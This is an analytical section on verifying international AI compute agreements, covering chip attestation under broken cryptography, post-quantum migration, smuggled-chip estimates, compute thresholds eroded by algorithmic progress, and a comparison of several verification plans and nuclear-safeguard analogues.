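A verifier can still rely on evidence it checked before the underlying cryptography was broken. Suppose a chip answers a fresh challenge in 2029, and the verifier checks the signature and stores the report in its own log. If someone learns to forge that kind of signature in 2035, they can produce a perfect report dated 2029, but they can't put it into a log that the verifier has kept since 2029. The old report remains good evidence because nobody could have forged it when it arrived. A zero-knowledge proof that the verifier checked in 2029 keeps its value for the same reason.

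Once a signature scheme is broken, the value of signed evidence depends on when the verifier received it, which a date inside the message can't show. A verifier that collects reports as they are produced will have much more evidence it can rely on than one that stores only the latest report or requests the whole year's reports in a single file in December.

The verifier can trust its own archive, but if it accuses the prover of a breach, other governments may suspect that it added the incriminating record later. To prevent this, the verifier can use a hash tree to combine each day's records into a single root, which it gives to the prover and several other states. Adding a record afterwards would change the root, so it would no longer match their copies. Trust in the records then depends on the hash function instead of the signature scheme, and the hash function is less likely to fail.

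Unopened commitments need more care. If a hash function starts to look weak, the prover can rehash the same data with a stronger function and submit the new hash while the old one is still binding. Hashing only the old hash would not be enough, because a second file that matched the old hash would also match the new one. The prover has to rehash the original data, which in the earlier example means keeping 60 petabytes of checkpoints for as long as anyone might ask to see them.

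The weak point in this argument is that the verifier may not know when the break occurred. States don't announce their codebreaking successes, so the public date is only the latest possible one. A report made ten years before the announcement is fairly safe, but one made in the last six months before it may not be. The verifier must also judge whether this particular prover could have found the break before it became public, which depends more on intelligence about the prover's mathematicians than on anything in the log.

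### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" but asked industry and government to upgrade quickly. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms.

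The NSA issued separate advice the same day to those who own, run or supply *national security systems*, the government's most sensitive networks, telling them to accelerate the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust pose additional challenges because their algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's working life. In its list of actions, the agency described them as possibly "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It did not say that the new discoveries affect firmware signatures or hardware roots of trust.

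*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, under the accompanying guidance, operators who can't upgrade a system yet may be able to use longer keys for an existing method, such as 3,072-bit keys for the older public-key scheme RSA. Eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Nvidia, Intel and AMD, whose chips sign most of today's attestation reports, are not among them.

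On 5 December, two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had independently discovered weaknesses in some internet cryptography during tests of its unreleased models. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, which according to the statement "have always existed". The firms say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematical principles. They are withholding their methods and bringing forward their own migration to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

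The two firms also say the weaknesses are unrelated to the papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are grid-like mathematical structures that underlie two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. The papers describe a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice problem these two standards use. The attack would need a large quantum computer. Anthropic told reporters that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted by Matishak and Martin).

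Outside cryptographers mostly agreed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed group that reviews such incidents, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The group expects improvements, and thinks the open question is whether they will reduce the computation needed to break systems in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources.

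NIST also assessed the results Anthropic reported. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their planned transitions, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that the agency is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them.

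These events are most awkward for a treaty because the US government and at least two American companies know of weaknesses that they won't describe. They haven't said which algorithms are affected, so a Chinese official considering American attestation can't rule out that the weakness lies in the signatures on the reports, or that an American agency could use it. Publishing the details would ease this suspicion but endanger everyone who hasn't yet upgraded. If attestation becomes part of an agreement, the parties will probably need a rule on whether and when they must tell each other about such discoveries.

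### Chips already installed

Two parts of an installed AI chip are hard to change: the identity key in its fuses and the first code that runs, which checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware. An attacker who breaks the algorithm behind the identity key can impersonate the chip, and one who breaks the algorithm used to check firmware can sign firmware that the chip will accept.

A firmware update might let such a chip create a post-quantum key and sign reports with it. The chip's only built-in way to vouch for the new key is the old one, so the chip must create the new key, and the verifier must record it, while signatures from the old key can still be trusted. The same principle preserves old evidence. However, the chip's first boot code would still check firmware with the old algorithm, so a prover could later load forged firmware that misuses the new key. The update would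 therefore delay the problem without making the chip secure.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive American networks, who face a similar problem, to triage equipment they can't patch. For a treaty, triage would mean deciding which chips' attestations still count as evidence. A verifier might accept attestations from older chips for a few more years, then rely on counting, sealing and inspecting those chips instead.

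The number of such chips is still growing. NVIDIA lists network cards and switches, including its latest generation, that attest from a hardware root of trust, and any device that ships with an elliptic-curve root today may still be running in the early 2030s. American rules for new purchases will cover only some of these devices. From 2027, all new commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms, and by 2030 owners must phase out systems that can't. Most AI chips are in commercial data centres that these rules don't cover, and the chips most important to monitor under a treaty may be in another country.

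Reports differ on the deadlines for the rest of the US government. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order signed in June gives agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, but requires the most important systems to switch by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. NIST (2026) published transition guidelines in October, but has since promised a faster timetable that may supersede them. Putting key exchange first makes sense when the main worry is that encrypted data recorded now will be decrypted later. For AI chips, signatures are at least as urgent, because they are built into hardware that takes years to replace.

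### Updatable algorithms

For future equipment, the NSA also recommends *cryptographic agility*, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without replacing the machine. It asks buyers to check that systems have enough processing power, memory and capacity for later updates. CIRG gives similar advice. If the H100 had been designed this way, a firmware release might have been enough to fix a weakness in one signature scheme, without a new chip.

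Whoever can replace a chip's signature algorithm can also change what the chip accepts as genuine, and so take over its root of trust. This complicates updates to chips in a rival's data centre, because China and the United States would each object to a company from the other country having that power. Requiring both sides to sign every update would address the objection, but would also let either side block an urgent repair. From a fixed date, the verifier also has to reject reports signed with the retired algorithm, or a cheat could keep using it.

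Cryptographic agility also has a technical limit. The part of the chip that checks whether an update is genuine can't be freely replaceable, or an attacker could replace it. So each chip needs at least one permanent algorithm, and designers want the most conservative one they can find.

The leading candidates are signature schemes built only from hash functions. In the simplest version, the signer chooses two random strings for each bit and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, it reveals the first string, and to sign a 1, it reveals the second. Anyone can hash the revealed string and check the result against the published hash. A forger would have to invert the hash function. A 256-bit message takes 256 such pairs, and a hash tree can gather many sets of pairs under one public root.

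NIST has approved two schemes of this family, LMS and XMSS, only for signing firmware and software. They suit a chip maker, which signs relatively few releases and can keep its signing key in a guarded device. They would suit the chips themselves badly, because each set of strings is safe for only one signature and the signer has to keep an exact count of the sets it has used. A key good for about a million signatures, one of the standard sizes, would last two years at one ping a minute. If the operator managed to reset the chip's counter, which is a risk in an adversarial state's data centre, the chip would use a set twice and reveal material for a forgery. NIST has also standardised a hash-based scheme that needs no counter, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long and signing is slow.

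Lattice-based signatures are therefore the natural choice for attestation reports, despite Anthropic's papers. At the highest security level in NIST's main lattice standard, a signature takes 4,627 bytes and a public key 2,592, compared with about 100 bytes each on a 384-bit curve. An H100's report and its five certificates would grow by about 40 kilobytes, or about 4 gigabytes for a full round of 100,000 chips, which is trivial for a data centre. Signing time varies because the method repeats its calculation until the result passes an internal test, about four times on average. This would make a ping's timing less precise, but a verifier that takes the fastest of a hundred replies would lose very little precision.

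### Two signatures of different kinds

In a more cautious design, the chip signs each report with two schemes based on different mathematics, and the verifier accepts the report only if both signatures are valid. CIRG encourages such *hybrids*. The same approach works for privacy if the two ends of a connection combine two secret keys, agreed by different methods, so that an eavesdropper has to break both methods.

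The benefit depends on whether the two schemes would fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being broken within the 20-year life of an agreement. The chance that both are broken is 1% if the risks are independent, but a little over 5% if half of each scheme's risk comes from a common cause that would break both. Since December, AI cryptanalysis has been a plausible common cause. Unreleased AI models found the undisclosed weaknesses and produced the lattice results in the same few months, and better models will presumably examine every scheme in use. Pairing a lattice scheme with a hash-based one should still reduce the risk, since the two have little mathematics in common.

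CIRG also wants NIST and other standards bodies to approve more public-key systems of diverse designs, even if some are less efficient. It notes that other results in Anthropic's papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may give attackers less structure to exploit. Slower signatures would hardly matter for an AI chip that signs a handful of reports a day during a training job lasting weeks.

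Two signatures do not protect against physical attack, because both secret keys would be in the same chip and a state that could extract one could probably extract the other.

### Replacing the hardware

Replacing the hardware is the only complete remedy for a root of trust that can't change. The NSA tells operators to plan for this where necessary, and warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacement later. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assumed, replacing all 100,000 chips at the site in the running example would cost $3 billion. Owners will retire many of those chips within a few years anyway as faster ones arrive, so waiting for the normal replacement cycle would add much less cost. Until then, a verifier shouldn't trust evidence from much of the declared compute.

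Replacing the chips would also be an opportunity to fix other faults, because the new ones could have openly inspected security modules and a root of trust that both sides had checked. But the parties would have to choose the algorithms before manufacturing began, and relying on just one would be unwise if public debate over the security of lattice-based cryptography had only just started. A chip designed now should probably have a hash-based check on its firmware, two kinds of signature on its reports, and spare capacity for a third.

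## Undeclared compute and the combination of methods

Even if every chip at a declared site had a root of trust that both sides had inspected and two unbreakable signature schemes, the verifier would still know nothing about chips that never report. Signatures, like proofs of training, can't show that no other computation took place.

The third premise behind a finding of compliance, that the evidence covers all the relevant compute, needs support from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared compute into two tasks. The verifier must account for all the working time of the chips at known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Workload certificates help with the first task. The second depends mostly on the ordinary tools of arms control and police work, such as satellite pictures, customs records, inspectors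 and informants.

### Chips that no scheme covers

Smuggled chips get the most attention. Their maker has lost track of them, so they don't appear in its registers or tracking software. The Chinese government may not know where they all are either, because they passed through many dealers and selling them inside China isn't illegal, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. In principle, a treaty could offer owners an amnesty for declaring these chips. But owners would worry about exposing their suppliers, and Washington would have to openly accept that chips had got past its export controls.

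Domestically made chips, such as Huawei's Ascend chips in China, raise a different problem because the other side has no sales records for them. Inspecting the factories would help. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Because few factories can make advanced chips, this is one of the more promising inspections, provided the host country allows it.

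Older chips fall outside a verification scheme because their makers sold them before it existed. Wasil and colleagues call them "legacy hardware" and see retrofitting or a gradual phase-out as the remedies. Other chips fall outside because they don't meet the definition of an AI chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of powerful AI. In its *Summary*, a 2026 update, it judges most ordinary processors and gaming-class GPUs too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects states to redraw that line as algorithms improve. MIRI also notes a growing market for chips built only to run finished models. These would probably be inefficient for training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway.

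Epoch AI notes that current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to checks on the end use and on sanctions lists. A treaty between the US and China would not give either side the right to inspect a data centre in a third country such as Malaysia.

### How many chips are missing

The figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 (90% interval 211,000 to 1,086,000). An older estimate of 452,000, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, looks similar but is in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's median is higher in that unit, at 660,000 (interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), because many of the smuggled chips are newer and faster than the H100. This median is about a third of all the AI compute in China, and about as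 much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method counts chips diverted from legal channels. Indictments and press investigations describe a dozen alleged schemes involving about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI reduced this count because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second method covers the black market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

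The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same chips are counted in both and the detection rate of a quarter is based on what is known about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. That is close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year, but Epoch AI modelled the black market partly on CNAS's method. Still, the publicly known cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the true number is very unlikely to be small.

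Individual transactions are much harder to find. For *Covert Compute*, a September report from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. Separately, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, the two sets of records cover roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

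Kondi's third case is much larger and less certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Kondi found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put Megaspeed's imports at at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The shortfall of about 50,000 is only an allegation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those GPUs reached China. A treaty inspector could easily have less to work with than Nvidia, which had both the sales records and access to the sites.

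For a treaty, the width of these estimates matters more than their midpoint. In the running example, a hidden run at the limit of 10^26 operations needs about 10,000 H100s for eleven months. Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, 130 times the size of that cluster. Even if a verifier cut the interval to a quarter of its width, dozens of such clusters could still fit within it.

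This doesn't mean a secret cluster exists. Chips sold a few hundred at a time belong to many firms, which mostly want them for their own business, and the smugglers were hiding them from American customs officers rather than treaty inspectors. China would have worries too. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, the world has about 22 million and China about 2 million. A Chinese verifier would need some account of much of the other 20 million.

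### When compute stops standing for capability

On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weakened the fourth premise, that the verifier has measured what the parties meant to limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed figures that AI companies usually keep secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

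A state could therefore have kept to a limit of 10^26, proved it with perfect cryptography, and still have built most of the year's Claude models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion for regulation, saying that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models if it stands alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude takes. A verifier without access could make the same mistake, because it would also have to estimate compute from outside.

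The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American framework for chip exports used a threshold of 10^26. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A year and a half later, the risk that a fixed threshold misses important models is at least as pressing as the risk that it covers too many.

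*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to measure the speed of progress, and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can carry out a run at the limit in eleven months today, about 1,700 chips could reach the same capability in the same time a year from now, and about 280 a year after that. One dealer told the New York Times, in an interview that Epoch AI cites, that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. After two years of progress at this rate, a single black-market order of that size could be enough for a forbidden run.

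The rate may not last, and a secret project would have to know the better methods, which the leading companies guard. The disclosure also covers only "most" of the models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26. If one of them took 3 × 10^26, and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but he identifies the question in dispute, which is how much computation the first really dangerous models will need. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. That seems about right, because each improvement in algorithms shortens the delay that a compute limit can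 impose.

Lowering the limit to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has recommended since June, is the obvious response, but it would make every check harder. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, the records of a site with 100,000 chips must account for about 97% of the year's chip-hours. At 10^25, they would have to account for 99.7%, and the hidden cluster would shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,000.

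### Measuring something other than the size of a run

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is especially useful to a verifier because a zero-knowledge proof can already show that a committed model has a particular next-word prediction error, at least for models of modest size.

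A model can improve a lot while its pretraining loss stays the same, because developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a treaty would need a common set of texts. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems.

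Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute that a company spends on making its AI more capable, instead of the size of any one run. It would then not matter whether two stages of training count as one run, because both go into the same total. But someone has to decide which jobs belong in the total, and companies would have a strong incentive to label capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count too much rather than too little, and note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. That rule would also be the easiest to verify, since a cluster's total use is far easier to measure than the purpose of each job, but it would restrict safety research and ordinary services as well. Their definition treats work that uses little compute as negligible,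 which is reasonable for a company but risky when a few hundred chips might one day be enough to advance capabilities significantly.

Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside the companies to check what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next AI. These measures come closer to what a treaty would aim to control, but they are much harder to express as a statement that a program can check. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

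Any agreement will probably still include compute, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. But the treaty has to include a procedure for changing its compute limit.

### What states can find out by ordinary means

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, and sort them by whose cooperation they need. A state can use five of them without anyone's permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require the suspected state to grant access. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chip itself, depend on rules for how manufacturers build chips.

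Unilateral methods such as energy monitoring can detect large sites more easily than small ones. Ten thousand chips running at 1,200 watts each, the maximum for an Nvidia B200, draw 12 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 10,000 American homes. That is enough to show up in grid records and as heat in infrared images. The 1,700 chips that might do the same job a year later would draw 2 megawatts. The 280 chips needed the year after that would draw about a third of a megawatt, roughly what a large supermarket uses, and a satellite could not pick out that much heat in an industrial suburb. A state can also disguise a large data centre as another kind of heavy industry or divide the work among several sites.

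Inspectors do better when they have a reason to look in a particular place. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, each with a narrow task such as counting the warheads on a missile. The chemical weapons treaty allows *challenge inspections* at short notice when one state suspects another, which gives the site's owner less time to hide evidence. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, a single inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. Location pings would be of limited use in directing such a search, because even the most precise estimate CSET described is a circle of about three times that area.

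Whistleblowers are the cheapest method and the hardest to predict. The US programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million. An engineer who reports a secret state project would be risking prison or worse, so the programme says little about how often such people would come forward. The number who know matters a great deal, though. If each person has one chance in a thousand of telling the verifier in a given year, a secret shared by 1,000 people gets out within the year with a probability of 63%:

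1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

With 100 people, the probability is about 10%. Better algorithms let a secret project use fewer people as well as fewer chips, and McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which would leave fewer people who could report the project. Interviews help a little because a potential informant doesn't have to initiate contact, and Wasil and colleagues recommend holding them regularly and in person.

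### How the main plans combine the evidence

Wasil and colleagues compare combining verification methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in another. Three later plans describe in more detail how the methods would fit together.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses taps on the cables between them, and a third uses external sensors, such as power meters, to record what the chips do. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

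The sensor layer uses power meters at a data centre to estimate all the computing its chips did in a month. The prover declares the jobs behind that total, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of them to check that they are real and took as much computing as the prover said. If the declared jobs add up to the estimate, no time is left for a hidden one. This method works on existing chips and doesn't rely on anything they report. As with workload certificates, though, a prover whose engineers are better than the verifier thinks can finish the declared jobs early and use the remaining time for undeclared work.

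In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more weight on physical access, arguing that inspections can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. They also favour a simple physical restriction that lets groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text involves little data, but it can't easily join a large training run.

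A rough calculation shows why. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it sends out 400 kilobytes a second. In ordinary training, the chips would have to share an update to the whole model at every step. For a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, that update is a terabyte, which would take 29 days to send over the same link. Developers can compress updates heavily, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Scher and Thiergart count advances in *distributed training*, which spreads one run over many distant sites, among the core difficulties of verification. The restriction needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors can enforce it without seeing any code.

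*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a jointly checked data centre like the one in Harack's later sketch. The plan is meant to work under four pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and distributed training that loses little efficiency.

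| Plan | What it assumes | When the methods could be ready | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A state actively hiding a forbidden run or data centre | No dates; states already use the unilateral methods, while some chip features need years of research | The best evidence needs the suspect's permission |
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will, and cheating by well-funded states | Inspections at once; one add-on monitoring device in under two years; most other methods after years of research | Telling training from other work when the prover disguises it |
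| Harack and colleagues | Distributed training works, algorithms improve fast, and the treaty covers even secret military uses | Rules for data centres within a few years of serious effort | AI in weapons and other mobile devices |
| Baker and colleagues | Violations that use thousands of chips for months | The layers that rely on people, soon; the technical layers only after substantial research | A prover could probably get around today's technical layers |

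### Where the plans disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that a state could train a large model across many small data centres, so they want verification to reach those too. Scher and Thiergart agree that sites of around 5,000 chips could combine for a large run, but would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller activities, partly to protect privacy and innovation. Their scope covers today's example of a run using 10,000 chips for eleven months, but if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a run with the same result would fall outside it within two years. Harack and colleagues' assumption looks like the safer basis for a treaty, though it means inspecting far more sites.

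They also differ over what intelligence can contribute. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for verifying computations, because states can't reliably learn what is happening inside one another's machines. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a full layer of verification. Both can be right, because a satellite or an informant may well reveal that a data centre exists but is much less likely to show whether a particular run there used 6 × 10^25 operations or twice that. Intelligence is therefore most valuable in the search for undeclared sites, where cryptography is weakest.

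Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Neither group has evidence from a comparable case.

The timetables conflict less than they seem to, because none of them is a forecast of when verification will exist. Scher and Thiergart's inspections could start immediately, assuming governments want them to. Harack and colleagues count their "few years" from the start of a serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical layers and say that everything depends on solving the research problems they list.

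The plans also have overlapping authors, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both contributed to the Oxford plan, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with some of their ideas.

### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked for decades that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined whether 24 of the tools that IAEA inspectors and analysts use have equivalents for AI, considering technical difficulty, the cooperation required, political interest and time.

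A public database was the best option. The IAEA's analysts have a system that gathers news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Researchers could build a similar database for AI, including chip shipping records, without any government's or company's consent. Its coverage would be incomplete, but it could make investigations like Kondi's routine.

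Voluntary reporting received a mid-range rating. Some states give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as extra trade data, and AI companies could do the same for their compute use. Such a scheme would encourage disclosures like Kaplan's, which changed outsiders' view of training compute in a single day.

The inventory received the lowest rating for now. Nuclear plants must give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, which the agency uses to check that the amounts add up. Inspectors could do the same for chips. If a site starts the year with 100,000, receives 20,000 and retires 5,000, they should find 115,000. If they find 114,200, the state has to explain the missing 800. Krawec hardly disagrees with Scher and Thiergart about the technique, but doubts the method because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Scher and Thiergart assume the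 political will exists and regard counting chips as the easiest thing to start with.

The sum needs a correct starting figure, however, and for China's stock the estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. A chip register would therefore be much more reliable for chips made after it begins. It would become more valuable each year as older chips wear out, but a state could also get more capability each year from the chips it had left out of the register.

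Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no equivalent for a chip that has finished a forbidden run. The agency's most transferable practice is comparing what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what everyone else reports. A state that hides a cluster then has to keep its declarations consistent with its electricity use, its chip purchases and its employees' accounts. Krawec's ratings are one researcher's judgement about tools that nobody has tried on AI, but the IAEA has a long record of comparing information in this way.

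### Which agreements could be checked

The table's judgements on sharing, pooling, emergencies and weapons come from Harack and colleagues, who compared what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. The other rows combine the plans' estimates with results from work on enclaves, proofs and re-running. Every entry for today's methods assumes that the prover gives inspectors the access they need.

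| Type of agreement | Checkable with today's means | Checkable after a few years of building | Dependent on unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | Slightly better checks on how the receiver uses them | Assurance that the receiver will never misuse them |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes | Nothing essential |
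| Declare the chips at named sites | Yes, by counting, sealing and filming them | Remote checks between visits | Remote checks that survive an owner who can take chips apart |
| Test models before release | Only between parties that want the test to work | Tests at a jointly guarded site | Tests that reliably reveal every dangerous ability |
| Limit training runs at declared sites | Only a ceiling, from the number of chips | Sampled re-runs, power records and limits on links between chips | Trustworthy logs from chips in an adversarial state; zero-knowledge proofs of the largest runs |
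| Ban large runs at undeclared sites | Partly, for very large sites | A register of newly made chips | Finding a few hundred or a few thousand hidden chips |
| Limit what models can do, whatever their compute | No | Evaluators working inside the developers | A measure of capability that holds across training methods |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond jointly | No | Perhaps | Reliable detection |
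| Regulate AI in weapons | Very little | To a limited extent | Detailed checks that armed forces would accept |
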